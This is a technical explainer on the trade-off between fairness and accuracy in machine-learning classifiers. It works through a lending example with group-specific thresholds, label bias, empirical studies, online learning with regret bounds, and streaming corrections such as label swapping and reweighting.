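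Probabilities in B are 0.2 lower than in A, so parity requires thresholds 0.2 apart. This gives t = 0.064, with thresholds of 0.54 for A and 0.34 for B. At these thresholds, 8 more rejections in A would reduce the number of right decisions by 8 × 0.08 = 0.64, and 2 more acceptances in B would reduce it by 2 × 0.32 = 0.64.

The lender now accepts 57.5% of each group, or 460 people from A and 115 from B. Compared with the single threshold, 40 loans have moved from A to B. The 40 people who lose a loan have an average p of 0.52, and the 40 who gain one have an average p of 0.42. The lender can expect about 4 more defaults and 4 fewer repaid loans. That is 8 fewer correct decisions in 1,000, so accuracy falls by 0.8 percentage points to 70.45%.

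Other ways of reaching parity would reduce accuracy more. Lowering only B's threshold, to 0.3, would reduce accuracy by 1 point, and raising only A's, to 0.7, would reduce it by 4 points.

### Why the last steps cost the most

The table closes the gap in four equal steps:

| Gap | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Accuracy | Cost of this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 0.50 | 0.50 | 71.25% | – |
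| 18.75 points | 0.51 | 0.46 | 71.20% | 0.05 points |
| 12.5 points | 0.52 | 0.42 | 71.05% | 0.15 points |
| 6.25 points | 0.53 | 0.38 | 70.80% | 0.25 points |
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 70.45% | 0.35 points |

Halving the gap lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, a quarter of the loss from closing it. The loss grows with the square of the reduction in the gap, because doubling the reduction moves twice as many people across the threshold, and their probabilities are on average twice as far from one half.

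The squared relationship depends on having many applicants with p near one half. If the lender could predict perfectly, every p would be 0 or 1 and the gap would equal the 20-point difference in base rates. Closing it with the smallest loss of accuracy would mean accepting 40 people from B who were certain to default. This would lower accuracy by 4 points, with each point of the gap closed lowering it by the same amount. Better prediction can therefore increase the accuracy lost in reaching parity, although accuracy would still be 96%.

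The loss of accuracy also depends on which measure of discrimination is used. With a single threshold of 0.5, the lender accepts 78% of the good risks in A and 61% of those in B, an equal opportunity gap of 17 points. Closing the statistical parity gap reverses the equal opportunity gap, with the lender accepting 74% of good risks in A and 82% in B. Closing the equal opportunity gap requires thresholds of about 0.523 for A and 0.395 for B. This lowers accuracy by only 0.33 points and leaves a statistical parity gap of 9 points.

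Accuracy gives equal weight to lending to someone who defaults and rejecting someone who would have repaid. If a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, the lender breaks even at a repayment probability of p = 0.8, and the group thresholds move up or down from 0.8 instead of from 0.5. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban's result also covers this case.

### Drawing and estimating the trade-off curve

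A trade-off curve plots the highest attainable accuracy at each level of the gap. A classifier lies on the curve if no other classifier is better on one measure without being worse on the other.

For the statistical parity gap and the error-rate gaps, each further cut of the same size lowers the best achievable accuracy by at least as much as the one before. This is because a lender can mix two classifiers by tossing a coin for each applicant. The mixture has the average gap and the average accuracy of the two, so the best classifier at that gap is at least as accurate as the mixture.

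To estimate a curve from real data, the lender can:

1. Fit a model of the probability of repayment in each group.
2. Choose a value of t and compute the two thresholds.
3. Record the gap and the accuracy on cases that the model has not seen.
4. Repeat for other values of t. To meet a particular limit, try a value halfway between one that is too small and one that is too large, and keep halving the range.

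This requires only one trained model, whereas methods that build the limit into training may need a new one for every point. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) compares three methods that each trace ten points from a single model with two that need a separately trained model for each point. A method that loses more accuracy than necessary produces a curve that is too low, so parity can appear to require a larger loss than it does.

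*Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024), by the same three researchers, gives figures for the census dataset Adult. Accuracy was 80.8% with a gap of 13.5 points between groups and 79.1% with a gap of 0.8. Reducing the gap from 13.5 points to 7.4 lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, and reducing it from 7.4 to 1.3 lowered accuracy by another 0.9. About 76% of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicted a low income for everybody would be right about 76% of the time, with no gap. The full drop of 1.7 points is roughly a third of the accuracy advantage that the model with the 13.5-point gap had over that simple model.

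### Estimating the curve from soft labels

Even the best method on a chart may fall short of the true curve. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, proposed a way to estimate the true curve without training a classifier. It uses only each person's group and a soft label, which is the probability that the person's outcome is positive. For statistical parity, it works as follows:

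1. Split the cases into two parts, and estimate the group shares from the first.
2. Choose a value of t between 0 and the larger group's share, and compute the thresholds. For the lender the upper end is 0.8, where A's threshold reaches 1 and nobody from A gets a loan.
3. Apply the thresholds to the second part. An accepted person with a soft label of 0.7 adds 0.3 expected errors, and a rejected one adds 0.7.
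4. Compute the gap from the acceptance rates, and use the halving search to choose the next t.

The team tested this on artificial data with known probabilities, on images that several people had labelled, and on Adult. Averaged over five runs, the estimated curve had lower error at the same gap than every competing method except MIFPO, which Sharma and colleagues say optimises a different bound rather than the true trade-off. Several methods stayed well short of the best accuracy even with no limit on the gap, so some of the loss of accuracy that researchers attribute to fairness may come from the methods.

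The estimate depends on accurate soft labels. For Adult, these came from a logistic regression, but the proofs assume exact probabilities. If a model were overconfident and gave nearly everyone a probability close to 0 or 1, the lender's curve would resemble the perfect-prediction case. It would show accuracy that no real classifier could reach, and the estimated loss of accuracy from reaching parity would be several times too high. The guarantees also apply to a value of t fixed in advance, whereas the search chooses each value based on earlier results. The number of cases required grows with the square of t, so the part of the curve near parity is the hardest to estimate.

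With limited data, a lender that has to move its thresholds to meet a limit on the gap can only estimate where to put them. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification* proves that this can add error beyond that from estimating the probabilities. In the Adult experiment, setting the limit to 0 produced a gap of 0.8 points. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) find in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that small samples affect the groups unequally, and they work out how a designer should divide data collection between the groups.

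A sample may also be too small to reveal the loss of accuracy. The lender's two rules decide differently on 80 of its 1,000 applicants. In each of these cases one rule is right and the other is wrong, so chance alone shifts the difference in correct decisions by about √80, or 9, while the expected difference is only 8. The lender would need around 10,000 applicants to measure a loss of 0.8 percentage points with a standard error of 0.3.

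### Limits on using different thresholds

The optimal rule rejects a man from A with a 50% chance of repaying but approves a woman from B with a 40% chance. Lawyers call treating people differently because of their group disparate treatment. The 1991 amendments to Title VII prohibit employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests, and US credit law generally bars lenders from treating applicants differently on either basis. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, acknowledge this problem but defend classifiers that treat groups differently as a way to reduce disparate impact.

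Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban also derive the best rule for a lender that may use group membership in training but not in decisions. It accepts an applicant if the probability of repayment exceeds

1/2 + (t ÷ 2) × [P(A) ÷ share of A − P(B) ÷ share of B]

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities, judging by the applicant's other features, that he or she belongs to each group. With t = 0.064, someone whose features suggest even odds would face a threshold of 0.44. This rule can't be more accurate at the same gap, because a lender that knows the groups could use it too. It also helps members of A who resemble B and misses members of B who resemble A. Whether it would satisfy a court is uncertain, since the lender is still estimating each applicant's group.

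Group thresholds also have practical problems. A lender cannot apply them without a record of each applicant's group. If many applicants share the same score, as often happens with simple scorecards, accepting all of them may overshoot the target and rejecting all of them may fall short of it. The optimal rule then requires a lottery among people with that score, which could be hard to justify to those who lose.

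### The case that the trade-off is real

One side of the debate traces the cost to a difference between the groups themselves. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, treat the statistical parity gap as a measure of how well someone could guess an applicant's group from the decision. Suppose an observer guesses A for everyone accepted and B for everyone rejected. With the single threshold, the observer is wrong about 37.5% of each group, and

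gap = 1 − 2 × average error = 1 − 0.75 = 0.25

At parity, the observer can do no better than chance at guessing an applicant's group from the lender's decisions. The lender wants decisions that reveal who will repay without revealing who belongs to A. Menon and Williamson show that the loss in accuracy depends on how closely an applicant's probability of repaying aligns with their probability of belonging to A. If the features that predict repayment also predict the group, the lender has to ignore useful information, but if the two probabilities are unrelated, parity doesn't reduce accuracy.

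Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a lower bound on the errors. In a simple version of the argument, a lender that accepts a share r of a group with base rate b has an error rate in that group of at least the difference between r and b. At parity r is the same in both groups, so their error rates add up to at least the difference in base rates. As *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out, at least one group must then have an error rate of half that difference or more.

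For the lender, the bound is 10%. The perfect predictor reaches this bound, since its errors at parity are 0% in A and 20% in B. In the example with uniform probabilities, the lender already misclassifies 29% of each group, so the bound has no effect. It matters most for very accurate models and for groups with very different base rates.

### The case that biased labels create it

The proofs assume that recorded outcomes are correct. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) object that researchers often blame biased labels for unfair models and then use the same labels to measure accuracy.

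Suppose 60% of each group are good risks, but the loan officers who supplied the labels wrongly marked a third of the good risks in B as bad. The records then show base rates of 60% and 40%. A model that copies the officers perfectly has a measured accuracy of 100% and a gap of 20 points. A model that identifies the good risks perfectly has no gap, but it disagrees with the records on 40 people from B, so its measured accuracy is 96%. Measured against the truth, the first model's accuracy is 96% and the second's is 100%. Measured against the records, parity lowers accuracy by 4 points, as it did for the perfect predictor above, where the base rates really differed. The lender can't tell from the records alone which situation it is in.

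In one simulation, Wick and colleagues treated the reoffending records in the COMPAS data as correct, removed cases until both groups had the same base rate, and then corrupted the labels against one group. Fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured against the corrupted labels but more accurate when measured against the original ones. When the researchers kept the real difference in base rates, enforcing parity reduced accuracy even on the original labels at low levels of corruption, and improved it only when the corruption was severe enough. They say that practitioners must judge whether the assumption of equal groups fits their own case.

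Real datasets with both biased and unbiased labels are rare. *ABCFair* (2024) used one on school performance and trained models on the biased labels. Fairness and accuracy conflicted when the models were tested on biased labels, but improved together on unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-off on biased labels did worse on unbiased labels, so choosing a method by that trade-off could mean choosing the one that best preserves the bias. This evidence comes from a single dataset, but the bias in it was not simulated.

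Parity does not automatically correct wrong labels. If the lender in the example closed the gap by accepting 40 people at random from the 120 in B whom the officers had marked as bad, about 13 would be good risks and 27 would be bad, so true accuracy would fall. To close the gap without losing true accuracy, the lender needs features that help identify the people whose labels are wrong.

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) shows when a fairness limit can recover the best rule from biased records. Suppose that in both groups, two thirds of the applicants whom the best rule would accept are good risks. If two thirds of B's good risks are missing at random from the records, only 40% of the remaining records for the B applicants whom the rule would accept are positive. A model trained purely for accuracy then rejects everyone from B. Under an equal opportunity limit, it could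 do so only by rejecting everyone from A too, which would cause far more errors. The best rule still satisfies the limit on the biased records, because losing good risks at random doesn't change its true positive rate.

Blum and Stangl prove that this works however severe the bias is, if B is at most a quarter of the population and fewer than a third of true outcomes contradict the best rule. Statistical parity fails when records are missing. Suppose the best rule accepts half of each group, but half of B's good risks are missing from the records. The rule can then seem to accept only a third of B, and a lender that enforced parity on those records would accept too many people.

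Their proof assumes equal true base rates and errors that fall at random within B. Sharma and Deshpande (2023) extend it to other kinds of data in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, provided that the most accurate classifier is itself fair and that this remains true under small changes. *How to be fair?* (2024), which revisits Wick and colleagues' experiments, reports that reweighting the training records corrects for a biased selection of cases but not for biased labels.

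Dutta and colleagues set label bias aside and argue that good and bad risks are harder to tell apart in a disadvantaged group because the available features describe its members less well. The earlier example of two groups with equal base rates, one with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other with 0.6 and 0.4, fits this account. Closing its equal opportunity gap by moving thresholds would lower accuracy, whereas better data on the second group could both reduce the gap and raise accuracy. Dutta and colleagues also prove that any fair classifier that looks inaccurate on the given data is the most accurate one for some ideal population. This is weaker support than it may seem, because the proof gives no evidence that the ideal population resembles the real one.

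The two sides mostly disagree about what the labels mean, which varies with the application. A missed loan payment is fairly hard to record wrongly, so a lender should expect at least part of a measured drop in accuracy to be real. Performance ratings and arrest records depend partly on the decisions of managers and police. An employer that trains a model on old ratings therefore has much less reason to believe that a measured drop in accuracy is a real loss.

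### How large the cost is in practice

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, measured the cost in four settings where an organisation could help only a limited number of cases:

| Setting | Cases selected | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail, Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people | White and non-white people |
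| Safety inspections of rental housing, San Jose, California | Limited by staffing | Higher- and lower-income neighbourhoods |
| Support for students likely to drop out, El Salvador | 10,000 students | Students over the usual age for their grade, and others |
| Help for classroom projects unlikely to get funding, DonorsChoose | 1,000 projects | Poorer and richer schools |

The first three came from work with government agencies, and the fourth used public data. Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy as precision, and fairness by comparing groups' true positive rates. They chose a threshold for each group to equalise these rates in one period, then tested the thresholds on a later period to check that they didn't fit only the old data.

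Without adjustment, the true positive rate in Kansas was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people. Using a separate threshold for each group brought the ratio of true positive rates close to 1, and precision changed by no more than 1 percentage point in any of the four settings. The result held in Kansas for shorter and longer lists. Choosing the best model separately for each group was no more accurate, and it was less reliable when a group was small.

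Rodolfa and colleagues conclude that the trade-off was negligible, but their results don't contradict the theory. In the uniform example, the lender also loses less than 1 point of accuracy, whether it closes a 25-point gap (0.8 points) or a 17-point equal opportunity gap (0.33 points). A 1-point change in precision can still matter on a long list, and in El Salvador it would amount to 100 students.

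They suggest two reasons why the loss of accuracy is small. A short list has a high threshold, with many people in need just above and below it, so swapping some of those above for some of those below changes little. Their models may also have predicted about equally well for each group. They expect larger losses where programmes reach more people or where the features are much less informative about one group. The lender accepts more than half of its applicants, so the first reason does not apply to it. It loses little accuracy because many of its applicants have a p near one half. It can check this on its own data by counting the people in each group whose scores fall between the old threshold and the new one.

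## Judging the trade-off when the model is updated online

A trade-off curve compares classifiers on one fixed population. A lender that updates its model after every case has no single classifier to place on the curve, and it can't know in advance who will apply or when. Computer scientists therefore compare the results of an online learner (the algorithm that updates the model) with those that one unchanging predictor would have achieved on the same applicants.

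### Regret and multiplicative weights

Regret is the number of errors the learner makes minus the number that the best fixed predictor, chosen in hindsight, would have made. Suppose a lender switches between two scorecards as it learns, and makes 2,120 errors on 10,000 applicants. If one scorecard alone would have made 2,000 errors and the other 2,600, the lender's regret is 120. A learner has low regret if, on every possible sequence of cases, its regret per case shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer.

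The best-known algorithm with this property is multiplicative weights:

1. Give each predictor a weight of 1.
2. For each applicant, pick a predictor at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follow its decision.
3. When the outcome arrives, multiply the weight of every predictor that would have been wrong by 1 − η, where η is a small step size.

With η = 0.1, a predictor with 10 errors has a weight of 0.9<sup>10</sup> = 0.35 and one with 20 errors has a weight of 0.12, so the learner follows the first predictor 74% of the time. Step 3 also updates the predictors that the learner did not follow, and this update requires the outcomes of rejected applicants as well.

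Sun, Ramirez and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Reducing Biases in Combining Multiple Experts Online*, give the guarantee for d predictors in this form:

expected errors ≤ (1 + η) × errors of the best predictor + ln(d) ÷ η

With a suitable η, regret over T cases is at most 2√(T ln d). For two predictors, this bound is about 167 extra errors in 10,000 cases (1.7%) and 1,665 in a million (0.17%).

### How two fair predictors can produce an unfair learner

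Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues (2018) proved in *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice* that a low-regret learner may violate equalized odds even if every predictor it combines satisfies it.

In their example, one predictor rejects everyone. The other is wrong about slightly more than a quarter of applicants in each group, both among those who would repay and among those who would not. Both predictors satisfy equalized odds. The false negative rate, the share of applicants who would repay but are rejected, is 100% in both groups for the first predictor and about 25% in both for the second.

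The table applies their construction to 1,600 applicants. Half come from each group, in random order, and half of each group would repay. The groups differ only in when their good risks apply. (Blum and colleagues call the harmed group A; in the table it is B, to match the lender's protected group.)

| | First 800 applicants | Last 800 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400, none would repay | 400, all would repay |
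| Group B | 400, of whom 200 would repay | 400, of whom 200 would repay |
| Errors from rejecting everyone | 200 | 600 |
| Errors of the other predictor | Just over 200 | Just over 200 |

In the first half, rejecting everyone is slightly more accurate, so a low-regret learner has to do it nearly all the time. It must allow for a future in which nobody repays, because rejecting everyone would then cause no more errors, and the learner could never make up for the extra errors it had made with the other predictor. It therefore rejects almost all of the 200 good risks from B.

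In the second half, rejecting everyone is wrong three times out of four, so the learner has to switch quickly. After that, it rejects about a quarter of the good risks in each group (100 of 400 in A and 50 of 200 in B).

All of A's good risks applied in the second half, so A's false negative rate is 100 ÷ 400, or 1/4. Half of B's good risks applied in the first half, so B's rate is (200 + 50) ÷ 400, or 5/8. The gap is 3/8, or 37.5 percentage points, although the learner made about 400 errors in total, the same as the best predictor. The proof covers every low-regret learner that ignores group membership. The gap approaches 3/8 as the stream gets longer and the second predictor's error rate approaches a quarter.

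The lender could have satisfied equalized odds by using the second predictor throughout. But if everyone had defaulted in the second half, that choice would have produced about 400 errors, compared with 200 from rejecting everyone. Equalized odds conflicts with a guarantee of low regret on every sequence, so a lender can avoid the conflict by giving up that guarantee.

### Learners that know the groups

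A learner that uses group membership could try to compensate B for earlier rejections. Blum and colleagues prove that such a learner can still end up with a gap even if it has low regret, but their proof needs stronger conditions: B makes up less than 49% of applicants, very few of its members would repay, and an imaginary opponent chooses each outcome after seeing how likely the learner is to reject.

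One predictor now accepts everyone and the other rejects everyone. In roughly the first hundredth of the stream, all applicants from A would default. An applicant from B would repay only if the learner's probability of rejecting them is about 99%. The learner has to reach that probability regularly, or it would fall too far behind the predictor that rejects everyone. It therefore rejects about 99% of the applicants from B who would repay, which is B's false negative rate.

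For the rest of the stream, everyone from A would repay and everyone from B would default. To keep up with the predictor that accepts everyone, the learner has to accept many applicants from A. If b is B's share of applicants, A's false negative rate is at most about 0.5 ÷ (1 − b), which gives a gap of at least

(0.49 − 0.99b) ÷ (1 − b)

The gap is 36.5 points if B makes up 20% of applicants, as in the lender's case, and 8 points if it makes up 45%.

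This result is further from practice than the first. At most about 1% of B would repay, and possibly as few as one in 10,000, so B's false negative rate is calculated from a tiny part of the group. Real applicants also don't repay or default in response to a lender's private probabilities. Blum and colleagues leave open whether some less extreme mixes of groups and outcomes would avoid the conflict, and their construction does not work when groups and outcomes are both evenly split.

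### Separate learners and equal error rates

Overall error rates, which count both kinds of error together, are easier to keep equal across groups. Blum and colleagues prove that if every predictor has the same error rate in group A as in group B, running a separate multiplicative-weights learner for each group keeps the groups' error rates approximately equal, whatever order the examples arrive in.

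Low regret alone would not ensure this, because one learner could match its best predictor while the other did much better. Multiplicative weights can't do much better. If the best predictor makes L errors in a group, then

(1 − 4η)L ≤ expected errors ≤ (1 + η)L + ln(d) ÷ η

Dividing these by the size of the group gives error rates. The best predictor has the same error rate in both groups, so each learner's error rate ends up close to that.

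In the stream of 1,600, rejecting everyone is wrong about half of each group, and the other predictor is wrong about a quarter of each. B's learner soon settles on the second predictor and makes about 200 errors. A's learner rejects everyone in the first half, almost without error. When A's applicants start to repay, it keeps rejecting them because the other predictor has already made about 100 errors and rejecting everyone has made far fewer. The two error totals become equal after about 133 more applicants from A, all of whom the learner has wrongly rejected. It then makes about 67 errors on the remaining 267, for a total of about 200. A single shared learner would have made about 100 errors in A and 300 in B.

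The separate learners still violate equalized odds. They reject half of the good risks in A and a quarter of those in B, so the gap in false negative rates is now 25 percentage points in the other direction. Equal accuracy is a much weaker condition than equalized odds. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that it would permit a racist admissions officer to admit everyone from one ethnic group and nobody from another, if half of each group is qualified.

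The error rates match because A's learner is slow to switch. Some algorithms adapt faster and keep regret low even against a benchmark that changes predictor partway through. Blum and colleagues show that these lose the guarantee, with an example in which all of B applies before A:

- While B applies, whichever predictor the learner favours turns out to be wrong, so the learner is wrong at least half the time.
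- While A applies, one predictor is always right at first, and then the other is always right. Each is wrong about as many people in A as in B.

A fast learner switches soon after the change and makes few errors in A, so the gap approaches 50 points. Multiplicative weights would stay with the old predictor and be wrong about half of A. The error rates are equal here because A gets worse decisions than the lender could have made, with no benefit to B. This is a strong reason not to treat equal error rates as a goal in themselves.

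To guarantee a gap below 5 points with two predictors, the proof also requires about 10,000 cases from each group. The lender would need about 50,000 applicants to get that many from group B.

### When the data come from a stable distribution

Blum and colleagues' impossibility proofs use worst-case orders of outcomes, so they don't show how often real streams produce such gaps. The proofs also concern rates over the whole stream, so a few early mistakes don't count as discrimination.

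If applicants come independently from one stable distribution, the conflict disappears because the learner soon identifies the best predictor, which is fair by assumption, and keeps it. Shuffling the 1,600 applicants would be enough to remove the conflict, because rejecting everyone would then be wrong about half of them from the start.

Sun and colleagues use this setting to pursue equalized odds directly. They keep four learners, one for each combination of group and true outcome. The lender doesn't know the outcome when it decides, so it picks one of the group's two learners at random. The method sets the probabilities to balance, as far as possible, the extra errors that wrong picks cause in each group. Once the outcome arrives, only the matching learner updates. The limit on the gap in error rates between groups does not shrink to zero, because it depends on the data and on how fair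 the original predictors are.

*Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback* (2019) drops the assumption that the lender sees every outcome. With very high probability, its method keeps false positive rates approximately equal across groups in every round, which is a stricter target than equality over the whole stream.

In a setting between fully stable and fully worst-case data, applicants' features and groups come from a stable distribution but their outcomes can follow any pattern. For this setting, Chzhen, Giraud and Stoltz (2021) show in *A Unified Approach to Fair Online Learning via Blackwell Approachability* that a learner can meet a goal and a fairness limit together if and only if, for every way the outcomes might behave, it has a response that would satisfy both on average. Calibration over all applicants and equal average forecasts for the two groups can be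 achieved together, but the proof uses a forecaster that gives everyone the same probability.

Calibration within each group generally conflicts with equal average forecasts if the learner can't see the group when it decides. When outcomes depend on the group only through the features, the best the learner can ensure is

calibration error + gap in average forecasts = distance between the groups' features

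up to a small rounding error. The distance is 0 if the features have the same distribution in both groups and 1 if they don't overlap at all. With a distance of 0.3, limiting the gap to 0.1 leaves a worst-case calibration error of about 0.2.

*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) considers learners that can see the groups. It shows that for a few fixed groups, such as A and B, running a separate forecaster for each keeps calibration error growing no faster than it would for a single group. The problem is harder when group membership depends on the forecast itself, as with "people whose chance of repaying the model overstates". Three such groups are enough to make the error grow in proportion to T<sup>2/3</sup>, faster than the error of the best known method for a single group.

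*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (October 2026) gave a method whose regret over T rounds grows roughly like √T across a family of groups. It requires applicants to be independent, but their outcomes may depend on the past. The regret bound keeps the model from doing much worse on any group than that group's best predictor would. It does not stop the model from doing much better on another group, so error rates can still differ.

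### Limits on the gap over time

Another approach writes fairness into the learner's task as a limit on the gap. For each month, let the excess be the size of the gap minus a tolerance. The learner tries to keep its regret low while the total excess grows more slowly than the number of months. Researchers call this a long-term constraint. A common way to meet one, known as a primal-dual method, puts a price λ on the excess:

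1. Adjust the model to reduce its error plus λ times the excess.
2. Raise λ if the gap was above the tolerance, and lower it (but not below 0) if the gap was smaller.

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Fairness-Aware Online Meta-Learning for Changing Environments*, argue that ordinary regret can be misleading when conditions change, because even the best fixed model may be poor. They instead measure regret over shorter stretches, comparing against the best model for each stretch. Over T rounds, their bound on regret for any stretch of τ rounds grows like √(τ log T), and their bound on the total excess grows like (τT log T)<sup>1/4</sup>.

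Like a cumulative score, this total lets good months offset bad ones. With a tolerance of 5 points, three months at parity offset one with a 20-point gap. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) distinguishes this total from a stricter "hard" one, which adds up only the amounts above the limit, so good months can't offset bad ones. The paper also adapts its algorithm to bound the hard total.

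Judging the trade-off also requires choosing which predictor the learner has to match. Bechavod, Lu and Roth (2025), in *Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints*, cite a 2009 proof that no learner can always match the best predictor that meets the limit only over the whole period. Such a predictor might exceed the limit for months and make up for it later, and the learner has no way to predict whether the later months will allow that. The usual benchmark is therefore the best predictor that stays within the limit in every round.

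Bechavod and colleagues achieve regret of about √T against that benchmark by dropping any option the first time it breaks the limit. Each option can break the limit only once, so the number of violations never exceeds the number of options, however long the stream. They also extend the guarantee to chosen parts of the stream, such as all hot days in an energy example.

The rule would work badly for a noisy discrimination score. In a batch of 100 applicants, chance alone typically moves the lender's gap by about 12 points, so almost every threshold would soon break a 5-point limit and the lender would have none left. Bechavod and colleagues offer a version that drops an option only after its violations add up to a set amount. Its benchmark is the options that meet the limit in expectation, but the total violation can then grow like √T.

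*A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (2025) calls the usual benchmark "very restrictive" because it excludes strategies that balance out over a longer period. *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (2025) lets the benchmark change from round to round, so no single option has to satisfy every limit in every round.

These bounds are weak over short periods. If the total excess can reach √T after T rounds, then over 60 monthly batches it can reach 7.7, an average of 13 percentage points a month above the tolerance. The bound on the average falls below 1 point only after 10,000 rounds.

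Some methods also limit a quantity other than the one the lender reports. Zhao and colleagues constrain the difference in average model scores, because acceptance rates jump when a score crosses the threshold, which makes them hard to optimise. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026) also penalises differences in average scores, and its guarantees cover the scores but not the decisions. If everyone in A scored 0.55, while half of B scored 0.9 and half scored 0.2, the averages would be equal, but a lender with a threshold of 0.5 would accept all of A and only half of B.

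### Choosing thresholds and classifiers by trial

A lender can also try several options on real applicants and gradually favour the best. For each decision, it learns only the result of the option it used, which makes this a bandit problem.

*Optimistic Feasible Search for Closed-Loop Fair Threshold Decision-Making* (Du, 2025) applies this to acceptance thresholds. For each threshold, the method tracks the average reward and the average excess gap, with a margin for uncertainty. It picks the threshold with the highest plausible reward among those whose excess stays within the limit even after adding the margin.

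Du tested the method in three simulations in which decisions changed the later mix of applicants. In the simulation based on German credit data, with the gap limited to 2 points, the final gap averaged 1.3 points under the new method and 3.1 under a primal-dual method. The new method also earned more. However, the best thresholds that met the limits accepted between 98% and 99.7% of people, and a lender that accepts nearly everyone will have a small gap whatever model it uses. Du also tested limits chosen to conflict, capping acceptance at 85% and tightening the gap limit to 1 point. Under those limits, the primal-dual method had the smaller total violation on the credit data.

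Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, published a method in October for choosing among existing classifiers, which can include language models and human experts. They score each one by

utility = accuracy − λ × statistical parity gap − cost of a prediction

where λ is fixed and expresses how much accuracy the organisation would give up for a smaller gap. If one model has 80% accuracy and a 12-point gap, and another has 78% and a 6-point gap at the same cost, the second is better whenever λ is above 1/3.

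The method uses Thompson sampling, which works as follows:

1. For each classifier, keep a probability distribution over its accuracy and over its acceptance rate in each group.
2. When a case arrives, draw one value from each distribution and compute every classifier's utility from the draws.
3. Let the classifier with the highest result decide.
4. Update its acceptance rate for that person's group at once, and its accuracy when the outcome arrives.

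A classifier with little data has widely varying draws, so it sometimes gets the best draw and is tried again. As evidence builds up, poor classifiers are chosen less often.

Regret in this method is the utility lost by not using the best classifier from the start. Kher and colleagues prove that it grows at about the usual √T rate. However, one part of their bound is proportional to λ ÷ √(share of the smallest group). For the lender, whose smallest group has a 20% share, that part is about 1.6 times as large as it would be with two equal groups.

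The method was tested on seven datasets, with streams of 50,000 cases and between 10 and 56 classifiers to choose from. When only the gap counted, the classifiers it chose on the Adult data had gaps averaging 2.4 points above the fairest classifier's, compared with 9.3 points when the classifiers were used in rotation. The method was compared twice on each dataset, once counting only accuracy and once counting only the gap, and it had the lowest regret in 12 of the 14 comparisons. It did less well on streams of 10,000 cases or fewer and when outcomes arrived very late, both of which are common in lending.

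The proofs assume a stable distribution, which rules out sequences like the one with 1,600 applicants. They also assume that late outcomes are delayed at random, but a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If the lender updated accuracy only from repaid and defaulted loans, it would be measuring precision, and a classifier that rejected most of the applicants who would have repaid could appear the most accurate.

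## Choosing and testing an updating method that limits discrimination

A lender whose gap grows as its model learns can intervene at three points in the updating cycle. It can correct new cases before the model learns from them, change how the model learns, or move the threshold that turns scores into decisions. Computer scientists call these pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing, and since 2019 they have built versions of all three for data streams. Most of these methods lack guarantees like those for regret, so the evidence for them comes from experiments.

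### Correcting cases before an update

When Iosifidis and colleagues worked with batches of 1,000 records in 2019, they tried two corrections. The first, label swapping, changes the recorded outcomes of a few people. It turns some negatives in B into positives and the same number of positives in A into negatives. The number of swaps in each direction is

swaps = (accepted in A × size of B − accepted in B × size of A) ÷ size of the batch

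For the lender's 1,000 decisions, this is (448 × 200 − 88 × 800) ÷ 1,000 = 19.2. Moving that many people each way would bring both groups to an acceptance rate of 53.6%. To disturb the model as little as possible, the method uses a second model trained on the batch to pick people close to the decision boundary.

The second correction, reweighting, changes how much each case counts without changing the outcomes. The 88 people accepted from B would each count 1.22 times, and the 448 from A would each count 0.96 times. Among rejected people, the weights would be 0.83 in B and 1.05 in A. The weighted acceptance rate would then be 53.6% in both groups too.

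On Adult, with the records in file order, label swapping cut the gap from 19 points to 4 and lowered accuracy by about 1 point. The model was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new case the most common outcome among the ten most similar cases in the previous batch. Reweighting worked less well overall and had no effect on the nearest-neighbour model, which ignores weights. Iosifidis and colleagues also tried restarting the model whenever a batch showed a gap. Because they tolerated no gap, nearly every batch triggered a restart, and most restarted models did worse than those that kept their earlier training.

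Label swapping may correct labels that biased officials produced. For a lender, though, it means training its model on records that show some people who defaulted as having repaid. If the original labels are accurate, swapping adds errors to the records of B, the group the lender has least data on, a problem that reweighting avoids.

### Why balancing the classes can widen the gap

Many streams also have class imbalance, where one outcome is much rarer than the other. Only 24% of the people in the Adult dataset earn more than $50,000, and a model trained for accuracy may fail to identify them. A common remedy is SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rare class by blending similar real ones. A streaming version, C-SMOTE, uses a window of recent cases.

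Balancing the classes can increase the difference between groups. In the Adult dataset, 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women are high earners, a gap of 19 points. To make high earners half of the data, each one must be given about 3.2 times its original weight. This raises the shares to 58% for men and 28% for women, so the gap in the training data grows to 30 points.

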